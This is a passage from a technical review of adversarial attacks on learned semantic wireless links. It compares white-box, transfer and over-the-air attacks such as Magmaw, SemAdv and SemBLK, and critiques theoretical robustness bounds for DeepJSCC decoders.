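In that study, Sagduyu and colleagues simulate an edge device that records a radio signal and a base station that must classify the signal's modulation as either BPSK (two phases) or QPSK (four phases). The encoder compresses each recording of 64 complex samples, or 128 real values, to a single complex symbol. The network at the base station classifies the modulation from that symbol without rebuilding the recording. The researchers generate 5,000 recordings and keep 1,000 for testing.

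The attacker transmits while the edge device is recording, so the perturbation enters before the encoder. The attack is therefore a source-domain attack, even though the perturbation travels by radio. The table gives accuracy under FGSM, averaged over SNRs from 0 to 10 dB on both the recording and the link to the base station. The last column extends the earlier estimate for QPSK signals to all four power levels under the same assumptions.

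| PNR | Targeted, BPSK to QPSK | Non-targeted, both types | Implied accuracy on QPSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| −3 dB | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| −1 dB | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0 dB | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

With Gaussian noise at −5 dB, accuracy was 0.88 in the targeted comparison and 0.91 in the non-targeted one. Averaged over all four power levels, accuracy was 85% lower under the targeted attack than under noise, and 76% lower under the non-targeted attack. These percentages imply average accuracies under noise of about 0.80 and 0.85, respectively.

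Even at 0 dB, noise did much less harm than a calculated perturbation at −5 dB, so the calculation gave an advantage of more than 5 dB in power. The √n rule for linear scores suggests an advantage of about 21 dB for 128 inputs. Measuring the full advantage would require raising the noise until it did as much damage as the −5 dB perturbation, perhaps to a PNR of about 16 dB.

By the same rule, an attacker who adds a perturbation after the encoder would gain only about 3 dB over noise, because the single complex symbol has just two real values. Strong compression removes most of the advantage of a calculated perturbation at that point, but it does not make the link safe, because plain jamming is then almost as effective.

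With only two classes, an accuracy of 0.07 is the same result as a targeted success rate of 0.93. The study therefore does not measure how hard it would be to force one chosen label out of ten.

Other comparisons with jamming are less exact. In the case study from *Towards Secure Semantic Transmission In the Era of GenAI* (2025), an adversarial signal 10 dB weaker than the legitimate one sharply increased the MSE, while the conventional pulse jamming example used a signal 40 dB stronger than the legitimate one. The 50 dB difference reflects the choice of scenarios, not how much power is saved by calculating the adversarial signal.

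### Perturbing the picture and the signal together

In their digit study, Sagduyu and colleagues also combined the two domains by adding a perturbation of strength 0.1 to the image before the encoder and another to the radio signal. At the same PNR, the combination reduced accuracy more than the radio perturbation alone.

This result is partly expected, because the combined attacker has two budgets and could match the radio attacker by leaving the image unchanged. It is more useful to know how much radio power the image perturbation saves. Suppose the classifier picks a wrong class once the attacker has closed a score gap of 1.0, and the image perturbation closes 0.6 of it. The radio perturbation then has to close only 0.4. If the score is linear, this takes 0.4 times the amplitude that a radio-only attack needs, a saving of 8 dB.

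Sagduyu and colleagues write that the image perturbation "amplifies" the overall attack. In the example, the saving is large even though the two effects only add up. To show amplification, a test would have to compare the change in the scores when both perturbations are applied with the sum of the changes when each is applied alone.

Few studies have measured combined attacks. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who updates the two perturbations in turn, each under its own budget, but its experiments cover the two domains only separately.

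### Colour pictures

MNIST digits are small, nearly black and white, and easy to classify, so an attack that works on them may not work on other images. In *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2024) repeated the source-domain attack on CIFAR-10, whose colour images have 3,072 values each. The encoder compressed each image to 20 values, and the SNR was 10 dB. Accuracy under non-targeted FGSM dropped quickly as the PSR increased, while Gaussian noise again had a limited effect unless it was very strong.

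The receiver in this system has separate networks for the label and the picture, so the classifier works directly on the received radio signal. A wrong label therefore does not result from a badly reconstructed picture, as it may in the digit study. Fallahreyhani and colleagues use a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and find that an undefended link remains vulnerable even at fairly high SNR. The basic result holds for harder pictures and stronger attacks, but the evidence comes only from simulations with pictures of 32 × 32 pixels.

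### Text and speech

Attacks on text links do at least as much damage. Researchers usually test them on DeepSC, a link built from Transformer networks, and score the output with BLEU, which measures the overlap between the sent and received sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU-1 compares single words, and BLEU-4 also compares sequences of up to four words.

In *SignDeepSC*, Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen (2026) attacked the transmitted signal of an undefended DeepSC model carrying sentences from the European Parliament. The SNR was 12 dB, and the perturbation had an L∞ bound of 0.7. BLEU-4 fell from 0.739 without an attack to 0.070 under FGSM and 0.033 under ten-step PGD, again the stronger attack.

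A second score, which compares the meaning of whole sentences, fell from 0.875 to 0.510 under PGD. This drop looks milder because even a broken receiver scores well above zero. In the same study, receivers with an essential part removed scored between 0.41 and 0.46, although their BLEU-4 was almost zero.

The perturbation in this test was large. If the signal has unit power per value, a change of 0.7 in every value has about half the signal's power and nearly eight times the noise power. Adding Gaussian noise of the same power would lower the SNR from 12 dB to about 2.6 dB, which would itself cause some errors. Comparing the attack with such noise would show how much of the damage is due to the direction of the perturbation.

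*Distributionally Robust Wireless Semantic Communication with Large AI Models* (2025) reports very different results at a much smaller bound. Under FGSM with a strength of 0.01, DeepSC still reached a BLEU score of 0.80 to 0.85 over a fading channel with high SNR. That attack perturbed the input instead of the transmitted signal, so its strength is not on the same scale as the larger bound.

The point of entry can matter as much as the budget. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, perturbed DeepSC at three points inside the transmitter, each time with an L∞ bound of 0.3 and an SNR of 9 dB:

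| Where the perturbation enters | Values per word | BLEU-1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) | 128 | 0.71 |
| Output of the Transformer encoder | 128 | 0.10 |
| Output of the channel encoder, just before transmission | 16 | 0.96 |

They predicted this order without running an attack by multiplying ε by the sum of the absolute gradient entries at each point. This product is the increase in the linearised loss from one FGSM step. Attacks with equal bounds can differ in strength here because the 128 values at one point may be much larger or smaller than those at another.

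The result in the last row seems to contradict that of Alhaj and colleagues, whose perturbation enters at nearly the same place and destroys the sentence. The difference in perturbation bounds is a likely reason, since a bound of 0.7 allows 5.4 times the power of a bound of 0.3. BLEU-4 is also a stricter score than BLEU-1.

The attack method may contribute too. Slim and colleagues used PGD with a step size of 1 under a bound of 0.3, so every step moves each value to one end of its allowed range, never to a point in between. A smaller step might do more damage, so 0.96 is weak evidence that the signal just before transmission is safe.

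The ranking of the attack points also changed with the task. When Slim and colleagues replaced the text decoder with a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, perturbing the word embeddings caused nearly all the damage. Attacks at the other two points left accuracy close to normal. A designer therefore needs to know what the receiver does with the message to identify the weakest point of a link.

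The closest work on speech concerns software that removes background noise from recordings and involves no learned radio link. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) examines targeted white-box attacks intended to make the cleaned recording contain a sentence chosen by the attacker. Its evaluation compares the output with that sentence and measures how much the perturbation changed the input. The same measures would suit semantic links.

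### What full knowledge assumes

A successful white-box attack proves that a damaging perturbation exists within the stated bound for the trained networks and simulated channel tested. Anyone can confirm this by running the link with the perturbation added, regardless of how the perturbation was found.

The simulations give the attacker up to four advantages: exact gradients, a known message, a known channel and perfect timing. They do not establish whether a real attacker could find and deliver the perturbation.

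The simulations are fairly realistic for a source-domain attacker who can edit a stored file, because this attacker needs only the gradients, the message and a reasonable statistical model of the channel. They are less realistic for an attacker who places a deceptive object in front of a camera.

A channel-domain attacker needs all four. At a million symbols per second, a digit of 40 symbols lasts 40 microseconds. Unless the attacker knows the digit beforehand, it has to recognise the digit, compute a gradient and transmit within that time. If the perturbation arrives one symbol late, every value lines up with the wrong symbol, and the perturbation may work little better than noise. By the √n rule, the attacker would then lose about 16 dB on the digit link. *DeepGuard* (2025) notes that the attacker also has to choose a power level without knowing how strong the legitimate signal is at the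 receiver.

The digit study makes these generous assumptions but uses a weak one-step attack. Its accuracy of 0.11 is therefore not the worst case, and it does not predict what an attacker with a radio would achieve.

### An attacker inside the network

Some attackers would have most of these advantages without special effort. *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener, 2026) simulates a link in which a relay station receives each CIFAR-10 picture from the sender and passes it on. The destination combines the relay's signal with the one it received directly. A malicious relay would already have a noisy copy of the message, and the destination is set up to receive its transmission, so timing would not be an obstacle.

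The relay also knows the destination's classifier and uses it to train a small network that turns each received signal into a perturbation. Once trained, this network needs neither the true label nor a new gradient. The attack is non-targeted because training rewards perturbations that make the classifier uncertain and move its prediction away from the one it would normally make.

The attack reduced accuracy by up to 89.42% of its normal value. If the normal accuracy in that case was below 0.94, less than 0.10 remained, which is worse than guessing at random among ten classes. PSNR also fell by up to 5.75 dB, although the relay's training objective did not include picture quality. This is close to the 6.7 dB drop in the digit study and is another sign that attacks on meaning tend to damage the picture too.

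The relay's position helps explain the size of the effect. The relay is halfway between the sender and the destination, and signal power in the simulation falls with the fourth power of distance, so each hop through the relay is 12 dB stronger than the direct path. The destination therefore learns to depend heavily on the relay.

This attack is hard to compare with others in strength because training penalises the perturbation's power instead of capping it. Sagduyu and colleagues also report no comparison with a relay that transmits only noise, which would require no knowledge of the classifier. They note that the attack can reduce performance below that of the direct link alone, in which case the destination would do better to ignore the relay.

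## Attacks without the message or the model, in simulation and by radio

Unlike a malicious relay, an outsider with a transmitter usually has neither the message nor a place in the transmission schedule. The outsider also usually lacks access to the receiver's neural networks and measurements of the channel.

Researchers deal with these gaps by replacing each unknown with a range of plausible values. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that works well on average:

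maximise the mean of L(x, y, δ; f, h, τ) subject to ‖δ‖₂² ≤ P

The mean is taken over messages x with labels y, possible receiver networks f, channel gains h, and offsets τ in time and phase. P is the energy limit. The attacker can finish this calculation before the sender transmits, so it no longer needs to be fast. However, a perturbation designed for many cases is less effective in each one than a perturbation designed for that case alone.

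### One perturbation for many messages

Suppose the attacker knows the networks but not the message. Each message has its own loss gradient at the receiver's input, scaled to norm 1. Let ρ be the average dot product between the gradients of two different messages. If the attacker transmits along the average gradient of many messages, the linearised loss of a typical message rises √ρ times as much as it would under a tailored perturbation of the same power. With ρ = 0.25, the effect is half as large, so the attacker needs 6 dB more power to match the tailored perturbation. Reusing one message's tailored perturbation on another gives ρ times the effect, so the attacker needs 12 dB more power.

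The number of classes also limits an attack that uses the same perturbation for every message. With two classes and a linear score, a perturbation that turns A into B also moves messages already in B further from the decision boundary. If the two classes are equally common and every message was classified correctly before the attack, no such perturbation can lower accuracy below 0.5, however strong it is. With ten equally common classes, the perturbation tends to drive every message toward the same label, which leaves an accuracy of 0.10 and makes a non-targeted attack look much like a targeted one. Deep networks are not linear, so they can depart from this pattern.

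A fixed perturbation also has a weakness: a receiver that receives it repeatedly can estimate it and subtract it. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, therefore trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into perturbations. Each random input gives a different perturbation, and training adjusts the generator so that they all work on unknown messages. Extra training constraints make the perturbations harder to detect and remove. The researchers also trained generators on a substitute network and used the resulting perturbations against the original.

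### Attacking one class without knowing when it is sent

Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, designed a generator called SemAdv for an attacker who wants to hide only one class, such as the intruder pictures, but cannot tell when one is being sent. The generator minimises

Σ L(target-class pictures, a random wrong label) + Σ L(all other pictures, their true labels) − R

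where R is the average distance between perturbations from different random inputs, so that subtracting it rewards variety. (One of the paper's formulas has the sign of R reversed, but its algorithm has it right.)

Nan and colleagues simulated the attack on MobileSC, a compact image link they built for mobile devices, over a fading channel with an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −4 dB. Accuracy on the target class fell by 17 percentage points for a digit in MNIST, 18 for birds in CIFAR-10 and 60 for frogs in a ten-class set from ImageNet. Accuracy on every other class fell by less than 10 points.

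The ImageNet result shows that overall accuracy can hide a selective attack. If the ten classes are equally common, a 60-point loss on frogs lowers overall accuracy by only 6 points, and losses on the other classes lower it by less than 9 more. The attack was much less selective on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, if accuracy on the attacked digit started near 100%, about 83% of those digits still got the right label.

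SemAdv was far more effective when the goal was to give every picture the same label. In tests at PSRs from −10 to −2 dB, the share of pictures that received the chosen label reached 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This targeted attack is easier than the selective one because using a common perturbation works well for it. When Nan and colleagues trained the Bahramali generator against MobileSC, the receiver also assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 pictures to one class, even though the attack was non-targeted.

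The power levels weaken the claim that these perturbations pass for natural noise. A PSR of −4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB gives a PNR of 6 dB, or four times the noise power. This is well above the 0 dB limit that Sadeghi and Larsson proposed for a nearly imperceptible perturbation. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Magmaw* that attackers who overpower ordinary mobile signals with their own typically need between −3.4 and +3 dB relative to the genuine signal. SemAdv's highest power falls within that range. At such power, an attacker might force a chosen label just by transmitting the signal of a typical picture from that class, so a comparison with this simpler method would be useful.

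SemAdv does not need the message, but its generator trains against the actual MobileSC networks, so the attack still requires white-box access to the model.

### Copying the networks

An attacker who does not know the networks can use a transfer attack. The attacker trains a surrogate, a separate network for the same job, computes a perturbation on it and uses it against the real system. The attack works better when the two networks have more similar gradients. If their normalised gradients have a dot product of 0.25, the perturbation has a quarter of the white-box effect on the linearised loss. Averaging over eight surrogates that resemble each other to the same degree raises this to 0.43, so the same effect needs 4.6 dB less perturbation power. Adding more surrogates helps less and less, because the figure cannot exceed √0.25 = 0.5.

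The other option is to query the real system and estimate its gradient from the answers:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + ηeᵢ) − L(x − ηeᵢ)] / (2η)

Here eᵢ changes only the i-th input value and η is a small step. For a colour picture with 3,072 values, estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a 20-step PGD attack takes 122,880. Perturbing many values at once in random directions takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate.

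Channel noise means the attacker needs many more queries. Suppose the loss varies by 0.1 (one standard deviation) from one transmission to the next, and the step is 0.01. The error in each estimated derivative is then about 7, and the attacker needs 5,000 repetitions to reduce it to 0.1. The attacker also has to submit chosen pictures and see the results, which someone listening from outside cannot do.

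*AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on 6G*, by Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues, includes both options in its definition of a black-box attacker, but its results do not show how well either works. The researchers simulated several attacks together, including false entries in a shared knowledge base and false reward signals for a routing algorithm. On a channel with only Gaussian noise, the bit error rate rose from 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. The gradient-based part of the attack assumes knowledge of the encoder's architecture, and how much of the damage it caused is unclear. The researchers leave hardware tests to later work.

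### SemBLK and its query budget

In *Boosting Physical Layer Black-Box Attacks with Semantic Adversaries in Semantic Communications*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) present a surrogate attack called SemBLK. They trained an image link on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then used the other 10,000 training pictures to query it and train a surrogate of its encoder. A second version needs fewer real pictures, using only 1,000 of the 10,000 plus 9,000 artificial ones from a generative network.

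To check each surrogate, they put it in place of the real encoder. Accuracy was 0.82 with the real encoder, 0.79 with the surrogate built from all the queries and 0.80 with the one built from a tenth of them. They used 1,000 pictures, so the standard error is about 0.013. The difference between the two surrogates therefore means little, and a tenth of the queries seems to have been enough.

They then trained a perturbation generator with the surrogate's help and compared it with three other attacks, at an SNR of 10 dB over a simulated fading channel. ATN is another trained network that produces perturbations. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

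| Attack | Perturbation added to the picture | Perturbation added to the radio signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| FGSM | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| PGD | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| ATN | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| SemBLK | 0.09 | 0.49 |

SemBLK clearly damages the link at both points, but its lead in the last column is doubtful. PGD did less harm there than the single-step FGSM, and a black-box method beat both gradient attacks. Either result would suggest that the gradient attacks did not work properly. Li and colleagues also limit the attack by how similar the rebuilt picture is to the original, and give no PSR. Without a common power limit, the table does not show which attack is strongest.

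It is also unclear how little the SemBLK attacker knows. With the surrogate in place, the original decoder rebuilt pictures at a PSNR of about 24 dB, so the surrogate must have learned the format of the real encoder's symbols. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so label queries alone would hardly teach it that format, and the training probably used more. The loss function also passes the transmitted symbols to the generator, which suggests that the attacker needs the message. SemAdv therefore needs the model but not the message, and SemBLK appears to be the reverse.

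### Unknown phase and timing

An outsider's signal reaches the receiver with an unknown phase relative to the genuine signal. If all phases are equally likely, the effect of a perturbation on the linearised loss averages out to zero. An attack on reconstruction can still work, since reversing a small perturbation leaves the squared error unchanged. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian and δ′ the perturbation rotated by 90 degrees. For small changes to an otherwise perfect picture, the average error over all phases is

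½ ‖Jδ‖² + ½ ‖Jδ′‖²

This is at least half the error at the best phase, so not knowing the phase reduces the error by at most 3 dB. It should weaken a targeted attack more, because such an attack has to move the output in a particular direction.

Timing matters because Wi-Fi and mobile networks use OFDM, which spreads symbols over many narrow frequencies called subcarriers, and a delay rotates each subcarrier by a different angle. In a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel with 64 subcarriers, a delay of one sample (50 nanoseconds) makes the rotation vary through a full circle across the band. A perturbation tailored to exact timing would then help the receiver on about as many subcarriers as it harms. Light travels 15 metres in 50 nanoseconds, so an error of that size in the attacker's assumed distance would be enough to cause this.

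One way to reduce these problems is to attack a part of the transmission that never changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed practical attacks on machine-learning wireless systems, called RAFA, that target the preamble, a publicly known sequence at the start of a transmission that receivers use to measure the channel. In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues class RAFA as physically realisable and the attack by Bahramali and colleagues as simulated. But the symbols of a semantic message come after the preamble and are unknown, so an attack on them has to cope with all the unknowns at once.

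### Magmaw, one attack for four kinds of data

Magmaw, which Chang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, attempts this for links that carry images, video, speech and text. The attacker has no access to the target's networks or their outputs and does not know:

- which kind of data is on the air
- the modulation, the coding rate or the assignment of symbols to subcarriers
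- the channel between sender and receiver
- the exact time and phase of the genuine signal

The attacker knows that the target is a learned joint source-channel coding link that uses OFDM. The attacker also knows the link's carrier frequency and the coding rates that published standards allow, and has measurements of typical channels between the attacker's antenna and the receiver.

As in the Bahramali attack, a generator turns random numbers into perturbations. It trains against eight surrogate links, two for each kind of data. At each step, the training program picks one of three modulations, one of two coding rates, a random channel and random offsets. It also repeats each perturbation to cover the longest possible message and shuffles the values among the subcarriers, so the perturbations cannot depend on a particular length or layout.

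The training objective is a sum of terms for four goals: a large reconstruction error, a wrong label from any classifier that uses the output, a signal that a detector network cannot tell from a clean one, and variety among the perturbations. For video, the reconstruction error is measured over a whole group of frames, because the decoder builds each frame partly from earlier ones, so an early error spreads to later frames.

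Chang and colleagues tested the attack over the air, with software-defined radios as sender, receiver and attacker. The tests took place in an indoor space of about 10 by 8 metres, and the distances marked on the floor plans are between 2.5 and 3.5 metres. The sender and receiver had a clear line of sight in one arrangement but not in the other. The attacker's signal arrived at a PSR between −20 and −10 dB, or 1% to 10% of the genuine signal's power.

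| Data | Damage under Magmaw |
|---|---|
| Images | PSNR fell by up to 8.04 dB |
| Video | PSNR fell by 8.29 dB on average |
| Speech | MSE was up to 3.91 times as high as under the baseline attacks |
| Text | BLEU fell as low as 0.338 |

In one example, the phrase "due to their geographical location" arrived as "due also their learning minister". The damage to images is harder to judge. On the project's code page, Chang and colleagues report a PSNR of 34.37 dB before radio transmission, 33.30 dB after it without an attack, and 25.81 dB under the black-box attack. Radio transmission lowered the PSNR by about 1 dB, and the attack lowered it by another 7.5 dB, which multiplied the squared error by 5.6. But the PSNR under attack is still slightly higher than that of the unattacked CIFAR-10 links of Li and colleagues and of Nan and colleagues, both at about 25 dB, though the images differ in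 size and content and may not look equally good. A fall of 8 dB from a high starting point therefore does not show that the meaning is lost.

Classification gives better evidence of that. Chang and colleagues passed the received data to three networks that recognise human actions in video and one that recognises events from pictures and sound. The average attack success rate was 81.6%, only 8.7% lower than for an attacker who fully knew the classifier. Random noise of the same power had very little effect. They counted an attack as successful when it changed the receiver's label, so the classifiers' ordinary mistakes do not inflate the figure.

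Chang and colleagues also trained targeted versions, which reached a success rate of up to 82% on the sound-and-picture classifier at a PSR of −10 dB. This is high for a perturbation that is independent of the message and whose phase the attacker does not control, and it shows that the linear argument about phase does not fully explain the attack's effect. The network may react to the kind of noise the attack adds, whatever its phase. They do not name the target class, so it may have been an easy one. Targeted attacks fooled the classifiers less often than non-targeted ones.

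### Which parts of the design matter

On the image link, Magmaw lowered PSNR by up to 5.68 dB more than a basic input-agnostic perturbation that ignored timing, modulation and data type, and by up to 4.85 dB more than one trained for unknown timing and phase. The two maximums may come from different power levels, but they suggest that most of the gain came from training on varied data and signal formats, not from handling timing and phase offsets. Separate tests support this, since perturbations trained on only one kind of data worked poorly on the others, and ignoring the modulation weakened the attack considerably.

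The Bahramali generator did no better than random noise in this comparison. Chang and colleagues had trained it on abstract messages, as in the original work, rather than on images or speech. In simulations by Nan and colleagues, the same design did more damage than SemAdv because they trained it on the link it was to attack. The training data and the surrogate therefore matter at least as much as the generator's design.

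The attacks' success at low power is somewhat surprising, because these receivers round each received symbol to the nearest allowed value, which should remove most small perturbations. In QPSK with symbols of power 1, changing one symbol takes an energy of 0.5. At a PSR of −10 dB, the attacker has an average energy of 0.1 per symbol, so on a clean channel the attacker could change at most one symbol in five, or one in fifty at −20 dB.

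Fading probably helps the attacker here. The receiver divides each subcarrier by its estimated gain to restore the original symbol. If the genuine signal has faded to 0.3 of its normal amplitude on a subcarrier and the attacker's has not, this division makes the perturbation 3.3 times larger, a gain of about 10 dB. Receiver noise also pushes some symbols close to a decision boundary. 64-QAM, the finest of the three modulations, was slightly more robust than the others. Its symbols are easier to change, but a change to a neighbouring value causes a smaller error.

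Encryption did not stop the attack either. Chang and colleagues added a public-key scheme in which small errors in the encrypted values lead to corresponding errors after decryption. Without the secret key, Magmaw still lowered the PSNR of encrypted images by up to 5.88 dB. The scheme keeps outsiders from reading the message but does not let the receiver check whether someone has altered the signal.

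### From a room to a real network

The radio trial shows that fading, unknown timing and real hardware do not prevent this kind of attack. Without a line of sight between sender and receiver, the link performed about 5% worse before any attack, and the attack was only slightly less effective. The trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation in which the perturbation arrives perfectly aligned. However, Chang and colleagues do not report a simulated run of the same attack for comparison, so how much power the attacker loses over the air is unknown.

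The setting also favoured the attacker. The surrogates were very similar to the target. The image link's encoder has eight layers, for example, and its two surrogates' encoders have six and ten. Chang and colleagues also test less similar surrogates in a supplement. The researchers trained the generator on 2,000 measurements of the channel from the attacker to the receiver, which they collected by moving the attacking antenna around. An attacker elsewhere would have to make such measurements nearby or rely on a general model of indoor channels.

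Distance also limits the attack. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so an attacker ten times as far from the receiver as the sender has to transmit 20 dB more than one at the sender's distance to reach the same PSR. A received PSR of −10 dB would then require ten times the sender's power, and walls would increase the power needed. The trial covers only short distances in one indoor space, so it is weak evidence for how the attack would perform in a mobile network with moving users.

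Whether the victim would notice the attack is also uncertain. Chang and colleagues argue that a PSR below −10 dB makes the perturbation look like natural noise, but whether it does depends on the SNR, which they do not give. On a good link with an SNR of 20 dB, a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB would be 10 dB stronger than the noise.

None of these studies attacks a deployed semantic system. Chang and colleagues built the target link themselves, and Nan, Li, Tahenni and their colleagues worked only in simulation. Semantic links have begun to be tested outside the laboratory, including in a Chinese field test on 4G infrastructure that Chang and colleagues cite, but their attack trial did not involve that network.

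Changing the received content to an exact, chosen result remains the hardest goal. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) considers an attacker between sender and receiver who alters the transmitted representation so that a cat arrives as a tiger. It calls such controlled manipulation highly challenging in practice, even though small changes can badly distort the output. It also notes that current semantic systems cannot verify that the representation they receive is the one the sender transmitted.

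## Mathematical bounds and formal proofs of robustness

Only a mathematical argument can show that a semantic link withstands every perturbation within a norm bound, because a failed attack leaves other perturbations untested. Researchers have derived a general lower bound on the power an attacker needs, and they have used software to check individual trained networks one image at a time.

### A minimum attack power

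Zhang, Shao and colleagues derived the general minimum. They conclude, against the usual view, that a learned link can resist attack better than a conventional one. Their argument rests on the decoder's Lipschitz constant G, the smallest number for which

‖g(r) − g(r′)‖ ≤ G · ‖r − r′‖

holds for every pair of received signals r and r′. Here g(r) is the picture the decoder rebuilds from r. If G = 2, a change of norm 0.5 in the signal changes the picture by at most norm 1.

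Let D be the total squared error of the rebuilt picture, added up over all pixel values instead of averaged. The bound then takes three steps:

1. Without an attack, the rebuilt picture is at a distance √D₀ from the original. A perturbation δ moves it by at most G‖δ‖, so the attacker can reach a target distortion D* only if √D₀ + G‖δ‖ ≥ √D*.
2. The noise on N symbols has an average total energy of Nσ², and the decoder amplifies its norm by at most G. Zhang and colleagues conclude that √D₀ is at most G√(Nσ²).
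3. Solving for the attack power ρ = ‖δ‖² gives

ρ ≥ (√D*/G − √(Nσ²))²

With D* = 100 and Nσ² = 1, the guaranteed minimum power for a decoder with G = 5 is (10/5 − 1)² = 1. Lowering G to 2 raises the minimum to (10/2 − 1)² = 16. The bound is valid only if the term in brackets is positive. With G = 20 that term is −0.5, so its square, 0.25, is not a valid lower bound.

Zhang and colleagues derive the first step by treating the decoder as linear around the received signal, but the step also follows directly from the definition of G. The result therefore does not depend on the linear approximation, which could be inaccurate because the perturbation that reaches D* may be large.

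The second step has a more serious flaw. Even on a noiseless channel, the rebuilt picture differs from the original because the encoder has compressed it. The proof by Zhang and colleagues starts with this compression error and then drops it without explanation. A decoder that always outputs the same grey picture shows why this matters. Its G is 0, so the second step would give it a distortion of zero. With the compression error D_c restored, the bound becomes

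ρ ≥ ((√D* − √D_c)/G − √(Nσ²))²

In the example with G = 2, a compression error of 25 reduces the guaranteed power from 16 to 2.25.

### Training through noise

A small G therefore protects the link, and training with noise should reduce G. For weak noise, the decoder's average squared error grows by σ²‖J‖²_F, where ‖J‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of the decoder's Jacobian J. Training reduces the total error, so it favours decoders that react weakly to changes in the signal. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) derives the same penalty for neural networks in general.

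But this penalty adds up the decoder's sensitivity in all directions, while an attacker can exploit the single most sensitive one. Suppose one decoder multiplies changes by 0.1 in each of 768 independent directions, and another multiplies them by 2.77 in one direction and does not respond to changes in the others. Channel noise causes the same average error in both, but an adversarial perturbation of a given size can move the second decoder's output about 28 times as far. The penalty also acts only near training signals, while G covers every possible signal.

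Zhang and colleagues' inequality shows that a small G guarantees a small noise error. They write that low distortion under noise requires a small G, but a decoder can have a small noise error without one.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a value of G for their decoder. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives upper limits on G for other DeepJSCC decoders, trained at SNRs from 1 to 13 dB. The limit was 41.9 for the smallest decoder and 215.6 for the largest. Adding an explicit penalty on G to the training objective reduced these limits to 6.5 and 25.5, but lowered PSNR by 0.72 and 2.01 dB. The limits probably overstate G because they are calculated by multiplying the greatest amplification of each layer, and successive layers rarely amplify the same direction most. Still, the reductions show that training with channel noise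 had left these limits much higher than they needed to be.

Zhang and colleagues set a damage target of 15 dB PSNR for CIFAR-10 pictures, which corresponds to D* = 97. At an SNR of 12 dB, the noise on their link's 768 symbols has a total energy of 48. The bracket is then positive only if G is below about 1.4, even if the compression error is ignored.

G is at least 1 for any decoder that can produce both an all-black and an all-white picture, because those pictures are √3072 = 55.4 apart and two signals with the normal transmit energy are at most 2√768 = 55.4 apart. With G = 1, the bound guarantees a minimum attack power of 0.011 per symbol, about a tenth of the power that Zhang and colleagues' own attack required. So even in the best case, the bound explains little of the robustness they observed.

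### The theoretical comparison with conventional links

To compare the two kinds of link, Zhang and colleagues need an upper limit on the power needed to break a conventional one. They consider an attacker who transmits Gaussian noise, which lowers the channel's capacity, the number of bits it can carry reliably. Once the capacity is below the number of bits needed to describe the picture to within D*, no code can keep the distortion below D*. The noise power at which this happens is an upper limit because a more efficient attack would need less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned link is more robust whenever its guaranteed minimum attack power exceeds this jamming power.

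Shannon's limit applies to every link with the same power and bandwidth, including learned ones. Jamming that forces the best possible conventional link to a distortion of D* therefore forces DeepJSCC to at least D*. The true minimum jamming power needed to push DeepJSCC to D* can never exceed the power needed for the conventional link, so comparing the two powers cannot show that either link is more robust.

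Suppose a link sends single Gaussian numbers with an average power of 1, the SNR is 10 dB, and the decoder halves whatever it receives, so G = 0.5. For a target distortion of 0.5, the published bound gives a minimum attack power of (√0.5/0.5 − √0.1)² = 1.21, but jamming with a power of 0.9 is enough. Halving the number causes a distortion of 0.25, and the noise and jamming, with a combined power of 1, add another 0.25. Restoring the compression error to the bound lowers the guaranteed minimum to only about 0.01.

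### The experiments

The case for learned links therefore depends on the simulations. On the conventional side, Zhang and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 pictures with BPG, an efficient image format, and protected the bits with an LDPC code. On the learned side they used a convolutional DeepJSCC network. Both links sent 768 symbols per picture at the same power. A second task used channel-state data, the measurements of the radio channel that a phone sends back to a base station, here one with 32 antennas. In every case the attacker knew the whole system and saw the received signal. The table gives the lowest attack power that reached the damage target:

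| Data | SNR | Damage target | Learned link | Conventional link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 12 dB | PSNR of 15 dB | 0.11 | 0.0075 | about 14 |
| Channel-state data | 10 dB | error energy 2.5% of the data's energy | 0.5 | 0.031 | about 16 |

The attack on the conventional link puts most of its power on the bits whose errors spread furthest through the code's parity checks, and adapts to how reliably the receiver has read each symbol.

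Zhang and colleagues define attack power as a total over all symbols, but their values make sense only as averages per symbol. A total of 0.0075 would be about 1/6,500 of the noise energy and could hardly disturb a working code. If the values are averages per symbol, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is 2.4 dB for the attack on the learned image link and −9.2 dB for the attack on the conventional one, so only the first attack would be stronger than the noise.

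Attacking the learned link took more power than attacking the conventional link at every SNR tested and in both tasks, so the direction of the result is fairly well supported for this kind of damage. The factor of 14 is less certain because each figure is only the lowest power that a particular attack achieved. Against the conventional link, an attack trained by reinforcement learning needed a power of 0.022, three times as much as the attack that exploits the code's structure. A threefold improvement in the attack on the learned link would reduce the ratio from 14 to about 5.

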